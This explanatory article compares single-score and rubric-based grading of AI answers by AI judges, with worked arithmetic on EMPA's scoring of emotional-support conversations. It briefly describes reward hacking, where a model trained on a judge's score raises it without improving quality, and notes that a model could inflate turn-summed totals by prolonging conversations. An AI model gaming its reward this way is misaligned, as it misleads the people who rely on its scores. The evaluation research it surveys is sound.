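# Rubric-grounded versus single-score judging of AI on tasks with no checkable answer and a hidden state

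## What are non-verifiable tasks with a hidden state, and how are they graded?

Single-score judging and rubric-grounded judging are two ways to grade the output of a large language model. Developers need grades to compare and train models, but they have more answers than people can read, so they usually have a second language model do the grading. Researchers call this model a judge, a term that also covers a person who does the same job. In single-score judging, the judge returns one overall number. In rubric-grounded judging, the judge works through a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, and returns a verdict and evidence for each one. A fixed formula then combines the verdicts. The choice of method matters little when a computer can check the answer, but it matters a good deal when no answer key exists, and even more when success depends on something nobody can observe.

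### A sum, a legal memo and a conversation

A customer buys five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. The bill is $280, which a one-line program can confirm. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 two other models' answers to this problem and asked which was better. GPT-4 accepted a total of $295, although it answered $280 when asked the question directly. Over ten mathematics questions, each judged twice with the order of the answers swapped, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements. When it was given a correct solution, it did so in only 3 of 20. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the example still shows that an answer key makes a judge's mistakes easy to catch.

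No answer key can list every acceptable version of a legal memo. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal writing, calls answers of this kind open-text. Two lawyers may reach opposite conclusions on the same facts and both deserve a good grade, and German examination law forbids examiners to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. The court's decision is not much help in grading a brief either. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a strong brief may lose because the facts are bad, and a weak one may win because the law plainly favours its side. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) calls tasks like this non-verifiable, meaning that no program can check exactly whether the answer succeeded.

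Still, nearly everything that makes the memo good or bad is on the page or in the law library, where an expert with enough time can read it. A conversation with someone in distress, by contrast, goes well if the person ends it feeling understood, or calmer, or able to face a decision. Those are facts about the person's mind, and the judge has only the text. "Thanks, that helps" may be sincere or just a polite way to leave. A hidden state, usually called a "latent state" in technical papers, is a condition of this kind, which decides success but which a grader can only infer.

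### What ordinary agent tests take for granted

An agent is a language model that acts over many turns, such as by sending messages and operating software, and its trajectory is the sequence of those actions. Testers usually check how the trajectory ends. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has agents serve simulated customers under a company's rules, then compares the database at the end of the conversation with an annotated goal state. The agent passes if the two match. A footnote in *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a later work on the same kind of test, lists what this check overlooks, including efficiency and the quality of the interaction. Those omissions are tolerable when a customer is returning a pair of shoes, but the check can't grade a conversation with a person in distress, because there is no database to compare.

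Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *EMPA*, a framework for testing how well models give emotional support, set out the assumptions that break down in such conversations. Four of them concern the task itself:

- **Observable states.** A tester can read a shop's database. Stress and trust are internal, and text signals them only weakly.
- **Stable goals.** The customer wants the refund from the first message to the last. A distressed person may at first need to be heard and only later want help with a decision, so advice that was wrong early on can be right an hour later.
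- **Verifiable success.** A refund has gone through or it has not. A person who sounds better may still carry the problem that brought them there.
- **Cooperative users.** A customer generally supplies the order number when asked. People in distress often avoid the subject, deny that anything is wrong or push back, while users simulated by a generic language model tend to be too obliging.

These assumptions about the task are conceptual, and the first matters most because a grader cannot directly check success when the state that decides it is hidden. The shifting goals and uncooperative users are not unique to emotional support, since legal clients also change their minds and withhold information. Without a direct check, the grader has to rely on process-level evidence, meaning evidence about how the interaction went at each stage, such as whether the person opened up or withdrew after a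 particular reply. EMPA builds its score from this kind of evidence by estimating how each stretch of conversation changes the simulated user's state.

### Four ways to grade

Zheng and colleagues' prompt for grading one answer is a typical case of single-score judging. The judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then rate the answer from 1 to 10. The prompt doesn't weight these six qualities or describe what separates a 4 from an 8. This is implicit judging, in which the criteria and their weights stay inside the judge. The explanation helps a little, but a reader can't tell from it how much depth counted relative to accuracy.

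In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers, or declares a tie, without scoring either. The case for this method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people tell two stimuli apart more reliably than they assign a value to one in isolation. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar advantage for model judges, since single scores may miss small differences between answers and are likely to shift when the judge is replaced with another model. One drawback is the number of comparisons, since ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. A preference alone also doesn't explain why one answer is better, but a judge can use a rubric when comparing answers, and some systems do this.

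Developers can also train a reward model, which learns from many recorded preferences to give any single answer a number. The classic recipe, which Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Arrow*, describe as typical of early work, rests on a formula by Bradley and Terry. If answers A and B have the numbers r_A and r_B, then

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The resulting scoring model is quick to use as a training signal, but its criteria are implicit in its parameters. A model trained against it may learn to raise its score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

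In rubric-grounded judging, the judge works from written criteria. It gives a verdict on each criterion and points to the evidence, and a fixed rule combines the verdicts into a score. Zhang and colleagues argue that separating these steps leaves less room for the judge's preference for fluent or rhetorical prose to affect the score. The argument is plausible, but the judge still decides every verdict, and the same preference can influence those decisions.

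### Holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics

Rubrics come from educational measurement, the study of how to test and grade students. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) compared the grades that many judges gave to the same student papers. More than half of the variability came from random error or the judges' personal preferences. A rubric is meant to reduce both by specifying what every judge should look for.

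*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, sorts them by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric calls for one verdict on the whole answer. The survey's example is the 1-to-10 prompt above, which it treats more as a forerunner than as a rubric proper. An analytic rubric scores several qualities separately. In *G-Eval*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had a model rate news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Their coherence rubric uses a scale of 1 to 5 and describes a good summary as well organised, building from sentence to sentence, and a poor one as a heap of related facts. An atomic rubric breaks the judgement into single yes-or-no propositions. HealthBench, a set of graded health conversations, uses this kind of rubric, and one of its criteria might be whether the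 reply tells the user to call an ambulance.

The word "rubric" has a looser meaning in AI than in education. Educators reserve it for criteria with described levels of quality and would call a list of yes-or-no items a checklist. Rao and Callison-Burch allow yes-or-no criteria, ordered levels and unordered categories in one rubric. Rubrics also differ in how many tasks they cover. The coherence entry fits any news summary, while an instance-specific rubric covers a single task and may specify the clause that a memo has to discuss.

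Scores on separate criteria may not be independent. A grader who likes an essay overall tends to give it higher marks on every criterion, an error known as the halo effect. Rao and Callison-Burch try to limit this by sending each criterion to the judge in a separate request, so the request to score accuracy doesn't include the verdict on tone.

The move from holistic to atomic grading took about two years. In June 2023 Zheng and colleagues released MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with a model as judge, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. G-Eval, published the same year, produced ratings of summaries that had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings (1 means the same order, 0 no relation), well ahead of earlier automatic measures. In May 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, which has 5,000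 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, by Chen and colleagues' count. OpenAI also compared its model grader's verdicts with those of physicians. The physicians who wrote the criteria came from 60 countries, and the benchmark covers seven themes and five axes of evaluation, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *PRBench* (2025) followed, with more than 1,100 tasks in finance and law and over 19,000 expert criteria. Nagl finds that in legal benchmarks and teaching tools, it is now common for an expert to write a rubric for each task and a language model to check the answer against it. Over the same period developers began to use rubric scores to train models as well as test them.

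### From verdicts to a score

The simplest aggregation rule is a weighted average. Jiang and colleagues write it as

s = Σ(w_k × a_k) / Σ w_k,

where a_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it does not, and w_k is the positive weight of that criterion. The score s therefore runs from 0 to 1. Here is an invented rubric with three criteria, applied to two replies to a distressed person:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
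|---|---|---|---|
| Names the worry the person has expressed | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Asks before giving advice | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids stock phrases of comfort | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5 | 5 / 10 = 0.5 |

With equal weights, reply A would score 0.67 and reply B 0.33. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides which reply wins or, as in this example, that the two tie. Because the weights are visible, a colleague can object to them.

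Ties like this are a general drawback of yes-or-no verdicts, because a few criteria can produce only a few different scores. Jiang and colleagues reduce ties by replacing a_k with a margin, which is the probability that the judge assigns to "true" minus the probability it assigns to "false". If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the criterion contributes 0.8. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, it contributes 0.2. Liu and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem with ratings from 1 to 5, where models often returned the same digit, such as 3. They instead averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability.

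To allow for penalties, Rao and Callison-Burch's version of the formula lets criteria have negative weights, which count only in the numerator, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. If a fourth criterion deducted 4 points for belittling the person's trouble, and reply B did so, reply B's score would drop from 0.5 to (5 − 4) / 10 = 0.1.

Every criterion in the table concerns words that anyone can read, and none measures whether the person feels understood. A perfect score would show only that a reply did three things the rubric's writer believes are helpful.

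### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated gradings, or different graders, agree. In a 1968 study that Nagl reports, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while the average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 graders marked each script on an 18-point scale, and the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on average. The graders had a model solution but no scheme for awarding points.

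Validity is how far a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Averaging 17 professors' scores removes much of the noise, but if legal jargon sways all of them, it sways the average too. A judge that gave one point for every hundred words would return the same score each time and be useless as a measure of legal skill. A score that varies at random cannot track quality well, but consistency alone does not make a score valid. Zheng and colleagues found that adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the share of cases in which GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the two answers swapped places from 65.0% to 77.5%. They still declined to make those examples their default, partly because higher consistency might not mean higher accuracy.

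Agreement between graders is open to the same doubt, since several graders can rely on the same surface cue. Yang and colleagues add that there is no neutral way to compare grading methods, because each method is itself a definition of quality. Lawyers who disagree about a memo can at least reread it, but rereading a supportive conversation may not show how the person felt, so two judges can agree about every line and still be wrong about those feelings.

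## How can a single score reward the wrong behaviour?

Zhang and colleagues built EMPA around an objection to single-score judging. They argue that when success depends on a hidden state and nobody can verify it, scalar or implicit judging tends to "collapse heterogeneous criteria and reward the wrong behaviors". The first part of this claim is true almost by definition, because a judge that returns one number has to merge its assessments of accuracy, tone and safety. The second part needs more support. Merging criteria discards information, but a worse reply wins only if something biases the merged score towards it.

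### Two replies with the same total

Suppose a judge rates two replies from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

| | Accuracy | Safety | Warmth | Concision | Total | Total with warmth counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply X | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 16 | 21 |
| Reply Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 20 |

A reader who sees only the two 16s can't tell that X contains unsafe advice. Of the 625 possible sets of ratings, 35 add up to 16, including one with a 1 for safety and a 5 for everything else. A developer also can't tell from the scores what to fix in X.

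So far the two replies are tied. If the judge counts warmth twice, the unsafe reply wins by 21 to 20, but if it counts safety twice instead, the safer reply, Y, wins by 20 to 18. A single-score judge never has to state how it weighted the two.

### Weights that nobody wrote down

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, examined how judges implicitly weight different criteria in Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. They asked the judge which answer it preferred on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and overall, without telling it which criteria mattered most. Averaged over four judges, models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.999 with their scores for style, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

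A correlation of 0.999 doesn't prove that the judges graded on style alone. Models that write well may also answer correctly, and most of the models had nearly identical safety scores, so safety could have little effect on the ranking. A second experiment gives stronger evidence because the researchers changed the answers directly. They altered one important fact in each of the top-scoring model's answers, which lowered its score by 13%. They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the original answers in an irritating, sarcastic tone without changing the factual claims, which lowered the score by 96%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%. These changes aren't equally severe, since one false fact leaves most of an answer intact while sarcasm runs through all of it, but few users would choose a pleasant answer with a wrong fact over a rude one that is right.

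The judges in that study are old, but two studies from 2026 found related preferences in newer models. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the notation for headings, bold type and bullet points. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so an indifferent judge would score 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, and GPT-4o 0.10. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, whereas four of the five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

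*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges of research ideas. A model rewrote 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences, each in several ways. Some versions changed only the style, for example by adding grand claims or emphasising novelty. Others changed the substance by removing supporting detail, introducing a flaw or adding useful information. Four general-purpose judges scored the version with stronger substance higher in only 50.4% of pairs. Ties counted as failures, so this is not quite the same as guessing. Without background literature to consult, Qwen3.5-4B succeeded in 86% of pairs, but Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in only 2%.

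Style also affected which ideas ranked near the top. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas and then restyled them, about five of the top 30 (16%) changed. Human reviewers found that 93% of a sample of rewrites kept the original substance, so real changes in content may explain a little of the movement. Telling the judge to allow for style raised its success rate only from 50.4% to 55.1%, while giving it a warning from a separately trained model that identified the style raised the rate to 75.9%.

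Judges have different hidden preferences, so it is hard to correct them with one rule. In Soumik's tests, Llama 3.3-70B clearly favoured longer answers and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large audit of judges that all used the same rubric for comparing answers, found almost no effect of length.

### Criteria that don't explain the verdict

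If a judge rates each criterion and also gives an overall verdict, researchers can check whether the ratings account for the verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, did this with the same benchmark and the same five criteria. They fitted the formula

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₅f₅ + ε,

where o is the overall verdict, each f is the rating on one criterion, each β is the weight that best fits the judge's behaviour, and ε is whatever the ratings fail to explain. They also tried a more flexible version, in which criteria could interact and the effect of a rating could grow or shrink along the scale.

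On average across judges and settings, the five ratings left about 55% of the variation in overall verdicts unexplained. The share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. It rose to around 90% when DeepSeek-R1-32B judged without reasoning first, so knowing all five of its ratings would have given little idea of its overall verdict.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) treats this remainder as implicit bias, which probably goes too far. Feuer and colleagues prompted the judge to consider how much each criterion mattered in the domain of the question. A judge that sensibly gave more weight to correctness on a medical question and to style on a request for a poem would look inconsistent under a formula with one set of weights. Whatever the reason, the finding does show that the five ratings explain the verdict poorly,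 so a developer who reads them to learn why one answer won may draw a false conclusion.

### Strong wording mistaken for real help

Zhang and colleagues also object that existing measures of empathy reward stronger emotional expression whether or not it helps. For example, a person might write, "I can't talk about the funeral. I just need to know what to tell my boss." One reply offers three paragraphs of sympathy, and another suggests two sentences to send to the boss. The first is far more emotional, but it dwells on the subject the person asked to avoid. A judge that scores the strength of the empathy would rate the first reply higher, although the person may well respond to it less openly or stop replying. Zhang and colleagues test this directly by replacing real replies with showy ones, an experiment that belongs with the side-by-side comparisons of judges.

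Evidence from outside emotional support suggests that judges respond to confident wording. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists attributes of answers that predict which one a judge will prefer. Assertiveness predicted the choice with 64.9% accuracy, depth with 64.7%, and acknowledging limitations with 58.5%. All three were associated with winning, so judges did not punish caution. Assertive answers may also be better on average, and a correlation can't show whether judges preferred them for their wording or their quality.

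Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, examined the cause more closely by making small edits to scientific claims. Seven judges had to decide whether each claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the wording or format. Others made the claim stronger than the evidence allowed, and human annotators confirmed that these should change the verdict. At settings where the judges correctly kept their verdict after about 94.5% of the harmless edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They were 12 percentage points better at noticing that a claim covered more cases than at noticing that it sounded more certain. They often kept the same verdict when "may improve performance" became "substantially and consistently improves performance". The experiment did not test how a distressed person would react, but it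 suggests that a judge can easily miss a model's overconfidence.

### Crowded and unstable scores

Most replies look good when a judge sees them one at a time, and single scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) gave 12 judges 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. On a scale of 1 to 10, the preferred replies often averaged above 8, but two of the strongest judges gave the rejected replies averages between 7 and 8.

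Clustering produces ties. The study used GPT-4's preferences as its standard. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave the preferred reply a higher score in 50.1% of cases, tied the two replies in 42.5% and reversed the preference in 7.4%. On a scale of 1 to 10, ties fell to 27.1%, but reversals rose to 11.7%.

The scores were also unstable. Girrbach and colleagues had each judge rate every reply ten times, with the usual randomness in the model's output left on. The steadiest judges gave a reply its most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least steady only 40% to 50%. Turning the randomness off would make the scores repeatable but hide how close each decision was. The researchers preferred the probability-weighted average that G-Eval uses. This and a related method raised average accuracy in picking the better of two replies by up to 5 percentage points.

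Essay grading shows a different kind of compression. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares 12 judges with human markers on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human mark and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Part of this gap may come from luck in the human marks, since an essay that reached the top fifth because its marker was generous would probably score lower with any second marker. The judges also differed greatly in strictness, so the same score can mean quite different things from two judges. On another collection of essays, two trained people differed by at most 1% of the scale in their average marks, while the judges differed by 15% to 33%.

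Noise of this kind doesn't favour bad replies by itself, but it makes close calls common, and a slight preference for polished or gushing prose can then decide many of them. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten newer reasoning models as judges and concluded that they were broadly trustworthy in aggregate. When the models marked answers right or wrong, changing the judge could shift leniency by as much as 56 percentage points, but changes in design rarely affected accuracy. Marking an answer right or wrong is much easier than judging a conversation whose success nobody can check, so these findings may not carry over.

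### Totals that grow with the conversation

Some evaluations score every turn of a conversation and add up the scores. Six turns scored 4 each total 24, while twelve turns scored 3 each total 36. A model can therefore get a higher total by keeping someone talking without helping much.

Averaging removes the advantage of length but ignores the order of the scores. A conversation that begins with a 1 and recovers with five 4s averages 3.5, and so does one that begins with five 4s and ends with a 1, when the person leaves upset. Using either a total or an average also assumes that each turn can be judged alone. Zhang and colleagues point out that a series of supportive turns can drift away from what a particular person needs. Repeated reassurance may be kind in every message but still leave the person without a decision.

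Adding up scores across turns is not always a mistake. EMPA keeps a running total of movement towards what the person needs, and subtracts from it when a turn makes things worse. A longer conversation can still earn a higher total, but only if the extra turns help.

### A rubric total is also one number

One weakness in the case against single scores is that a rubric with equal weights would also give replies X and Y the same 16. But the rubric also records the separate ratings, so a developer can count safety twice and find that Y scores higher, without having the replies judged again.

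This works only if a formula computes the total. In Feuer and colleagues' experiment on unexplained verdicts, the judge rated each criterion but then chose the overall verdict itself. Soumik's rubric prompts used the same arrangement. The large remainder that the ratings didn't explain is therefore evidence against showing a judge a rubric and then letting it decide freely. A fixed rule would remove that remainder, because the total would depend only on the ratings.

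A fixed rule can't correct the ratings, though. In the same experiment, the scores on most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. When scores rise and fall together this closely, changing the weights hardly changes the ranking. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that judges often conflate distinct qualities, such as fluency and relevance. The judges that Ji and colleagues tested scored novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity separately, but style still affected their scores. Adding more judges may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave several judges the same written criteria. On criteria with ordered levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human ratings.

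### Vetoes

More importantly, a written rule can prevent a high score on one quality from offsetting a low score on another. In a weighted average, a 5 for warmth makes up for a 2 for safety. If the rule instead requires at least 3 for safety, reply X fails however warm it is. Zhang and colleagues use such a condition, which they call an energy gate. EMPA doesn't count a conversation as a success until the model's helpful actions add up to a set minimum. The model gets no credit if the simulated user calms down while the model does almost nothing.

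Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the judges themselves in their study of edited claims. A useful judge has to ignore harmless edits and notice important ones. If a developer averaged the scores for these two abilities, with 70% of the weight on ignoring harmless edits, a broken judge that gives every claim the same verdict would score 0.70. The real judges in the study scored 0.945 for ignoring harmless edits and 0.319 for noticing important ones. Their weighted average would be about 0.76, barely higher than that of a judge that never reads the claim. Chen and colleagues therefore report both scores, and if a judge reacts to too many harmless edits, they treat its score for noticing important ones as uninterpretable.

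With a veto, one mistaken verdict is enough to fail an acceptable reply. Suppose a judge wrongly fails an acceptable reply on each veto criterion 5% of the time. With ten such criteria and independent errors, it would reject about 40% of acceptable replies. If the criteria were averaged instead, each error would only lower the score. This is a good reason to reserve vetoes for a few serious failures that the judge can recognise reliably.

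A single-score prompt can also include a veto, such as an instruction to give any unsafe reply a 1. But a score of 4 doesn't show whether the judge rated the reply as safe, overlooked the instruction, or let the reply's other qualities outweigh the danger.

### Why people still want one number

Refusing to combine criteria is not practical either. Feuer and colleagues (2024) propose calling one model better aligned than another if it does better on world knowledge, instruction following and safety alike. This rule needs no weights, but it gives no ranking when each model wins on at least one criterion, so it can't rank X against Y. A company that has to choose one model to release, or a laboratory that can test only 30 ideas, still has to decide in those cases, and any decision implies a judgement about how much gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another.

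Rankings look tidier than the judgements behind them. Arena-Hard-Auto converts verdicts into wins and losses and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them. In a 2025 study, Feuer and colleagues found that the criterion scores explained less than half of the variation before this step and at least 99.8% after it. They see this as hiding uncertainty. Part of the improvement is legitimate, because combining hundreds of verdicts cancels random errors, but it does not cancel a shared preference for style.

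Overall impressions may also contain information that a list of criteria leaves out. A reply can satisfy every item and still feel mechanical. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers recovered the intended order of quality better by comparing answers than by scoring them against a rubric. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of writing by language learners, reports a similar result for scores. A human rater's overall marks correlated with the averaged scores for logicality at 0.762, compared with 0.723 for the same rater's marks for logicality itself. The two other criteria showed the same pattern.

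That result may instead reflect a halo effect in the averaged criterion scores, a possibility the study itself raises. If so, an overall mark would match those scores well without measuring logicality at all. An overall score can predict a list of criterion scores and still fail to show that a learner writes fluently but argues badly, just as a total of 16 fails to show that a reply is warm but unsafe.

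## How does a rubric turn a conversation into step-by-step evidence?

EMPA extends rubric grading from single replies to whole conversations. Zhang and colleagues have a judge rate each short stretch of a conversation against a rubric. A formula turns each stretch's ratings into a step through a three-dimensional space, and the steps form a path that a developer can trace back to particular sentences. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and doing so is the quickest way to see what the method adds and where it is weak.

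### The person on the card

EMPA's scenarios begin with real conversations collected by a professional team. A language model picked out the passages in which someone needed empathy, and its accuracy was 91% in a manual check of 200 samples. A generator then uses the psychological features of a passage to invent a person with a life history, a set of needs and a crisis. Zhang and colleagues call this description a persona card.

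One card describes Lin Xiaoyue, a 23-year-old who has quit her job to prepare for a graduate entrance exam. She wants to become an investigative journalist. She studies from six in the morning until eleven at night, but her mock exam scores have stopped improving, and she wonders whether leaving work was a mistake. Slogans such as "Hard work always pays off" irritate her, and so does anyone who tells her it's fine if she doesn't get in.

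The card ranks her needs on three axes, which the rest of the method also uses:

- The cognitive axis concerns whether the model works out what is driving the person's feelings and, where it would help, offers a clearer way to see the problem.
- The affective axis concerns whether the person feels seen and accepted.
- The motivational axis, which Zhang and colleagues also call proactive, concerns whether the person becomes more able and willing to act. Advice alone doesn't count.

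Lin's motivational need is high, her affective need is medium and her cognitive need is low. She already has a study plan and wants a reason to keep going. The card also sets an empathy threshold, which measures how hard the person is to reach. Lin's is medium, so she dislikes canned sympathy but responds to sincerity, even when it is clumsy.

Zhang and colleagues have written more than 1,000 scenarios. The benchmark uses 30 of them, covering six areas of life such as work, health and relationships. Half of the 30 people have a high threshold and reject generic comfort. Five scenarios are extreme, 11 hard, 10 medium and 4 easy, based on how distressed the person is at the start. The paper's main text gives the share of hard and extreme cases as 86.7%, which is correct only if the medium ones are included.

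### Four roles

Four participants take part in each test. A language model plays Lin, the tested model talks to her, the judge rates what happens, and a fourth model, the director, manages the scene. They work in a loop:

1. The simulated user writes a message based on the card, her memories and any guidance from the director.
2. The tested model replies. It has the conversation so far but not the card.
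3. After a fixed number of exchanges, which can be as few as one, the judge rates the latest stretch with the card in front of it.
4. A formula updates the estimate of the user's state and checks whether the conversation has succeeded or failed.
5. If it has done neither, the director decides whether to continue and how the user should behave next.

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same team, describes the director's role in more detail. The scenario's writers hold back some memories and plot twists, and the director chooses when to release them. Lin's card includes a memory of a classmate whose star projector, built from scrap over a whole term, burned out within a minute. The director might have her bring this up once she begins to trust the model. It can also tell the user to become more defensive. The director acts only through a fixed list of commands,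 and the system logs each one so a developer can check later what it changed. Conversations in that report lasted between 12 and 45 turns.

The team splits the work because a model that both plays the user and scores the conversation may score itself leniently. The earlier report faults SAGE, another test of emotional support, for combining those two jobs. In EMPA the simulated user doesn't know the scoring criteria, so it can't steer the conversation towards them.

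### Where the person starts

Before the first message, the judge fills in a rubric of nine indicators that measure how much support the person lacks on the three axes. A fixed key converts the level on each indicator into points, which are weighted by 1, 1.5 or 2. The results form the starting state, which is three negative numbers. Zero on all three axes represents an ideal balance.

Suppose the judge gives Lin a starting state of

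P = (−7, −14, −25),

in the order cognitive, affective, motivational. These numbers and all the ratings below are invented for illustration, although they follow the priorities on her card. The overall size of her deficit is the length of this vector, written |P|:

|P| = √(7² + 14² + 25²) = √870 ≈ 29.5.

Scenarios in the team's larger pool average 32.3, with a standard deviation of 4.5, so Lin would count as a medium case.

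A single difficulty score of 29.5 would not show that more than half of Lin's points are on one axis. With three separate numbers, the formula can give the same reply a different result for Lin than for someone whose main trouble is confusion.

### Rating a stretch of conversation

The second rubric has six parts, because the judge rates progress and regression separately on each axis. For each part it gives a level, a quotation from the conversation and a reason. A fixed key then supplies the points:

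| | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on any axis | +1 | +3 |
| Regression, cognitive | −2 | −4 |
| Regression, affective or motivational | −2 | −5 |

Zhang and colleagues justify the extra point for severe affective and motivational errors on the grounds that they are hard to repair. A model can correct a misread fact, but making a person feel worthless damages the relationship. The scoring key also deliberately weights losses more heavily than gains. Two higher-level gains add 6 points, which barely makes up for one severe motivational error, and a lower-level gain and a lower-level loss on the same axis add up to −1.

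The judge's instructions serve the same purpose. The judge must first collect evidence, then compare it with the description of every level, and only then choose a level. It should not let credit on one count cancel a fault on another, and it should resist the halo effect. The instructions also state that negative scores are "the norm, not the exception". That may correct the generosity of many judges, but it also sets an expectation of negative scores before the judge has read any of the conversation.

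The record might look like this for two invented replies to Lin. The first gives study advice: "Your scores have stalled because you reread instead of testing yourself. Do a past paper every morning and stop worrying about the rest." The second affirms her choice: "You left your job because you want to report on things that people would rather hide. After months of seventeen-hour days, no wonder you're worn out."

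| Reply | Axis | Points | Quotation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Cognitive | +1 | "Your scores have stalled" | Picks up what set off her doubts |
| Advice | Affective | −2 | "stop worrying about the rest" | Brushes her exhaustion aside |
| Advice | Motivational | −2 | "Do a past paper every morning" | Treats a loss of purpose as poor technique |
| Affirmation | Cognitive | 0 | none | Adds nothing she didn't know |
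| Affirmation | Affective | +1 | "no wonder you're worn out" | Accepts how she feels |
| Affirmation | Motivational | +3 | "because you want to report" | Connects the effort to her original reason |

A developer who disagrees with a rating can point to the row and dispute it. For example, it's debatable whether one sentence about journalism deserves the higher level of motivational progress.

The quotation lets readers trace each rating to the model's words, but it can't show whether "stop worrying about the rest" hurt Lin or made her laugh.

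### From ratings to effective work

The three net ratings form a vector v, which represents the model's action during that stretch. For the advice, v = (+1, −2, −2). For the affirmation, v = (0, +1, +3). Their sizes are

|v| = √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3.00 for the advice, and

|v| = √(0 + 1 + 9) ≈ 3.16 for the affirmation.

A score based on size alone barely separates them, even though one reply sets Lin back and the other helps. EMPA therefore compares the action with the direction Lin needs to move in. This ideal direction runs from her current state straight towards zero:

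v* = −P / |P| = (7, 14, 25) / 29.5 ≈ (0.24, 0.47, 0.85).

Dividing by the length keeps only the direction. The effective work of a reply is the part of its action that lies along this line:

work = v · v* = |v| × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between what the model did and what the person needed. To calculate it, multiply the matching components and add the results:

- The advice does 0.24 × 1 − 0.47 × 2 − 0.85 × 2 ≈ −2.41.
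- The affirmation does 0.47 × 1 + 0.85 × 3 ≈ +3.02.

The terms "work" and "energy" come from physics, but the formula is a weighted sum like the one used to combine verdicts on a single reply. The difference is that Lin's weights of 0.24, 0.47 and 0.85 follow from her deficits instead of being chosen directly.

The weights aren't strictly needed to rank the two replies above correctly, since the raw points add up to −3 for the advice and +4 for the affirmation. A third reply shows their benefit better. If the model gives Lin an insightful explanation of why she always has to prove herself, and the judge rates it (+3, +1, 0), its points add up to 4 and its size is 3.16, the same as for the affirmation. But its effective work is only 1.19, because its highest rating is for the need she ranks lowest. For someone with a large cognitive deficit, the explanation would rank above the affirmation.

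After each rating, the formula moves the state by the same vector:

P(t) = P(t−1) + v(t).

The advice would take Lin to (−6, −16, −27), at a distance of 32.0 from zero. The affirmation would take her to (−7, −13, −22), at a distance of 26.5. The ideal direction is then recalculated from her new position, so the weights change during the conversation. If the judge rated eight affirmations in a row at (0, +1, +3), Lin's state would be (−7, −6, −1), and her largest remaining need would be cognitive. The first affirmation would do 3.02 of work, but a ninth would do only 0.97. A tenth would do −0.11, because her motivational score would already have passed zero. The method can therefore detect when reassurance stops helping, even if the judge keeps rating it highly.

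### When a conversation counts as a success

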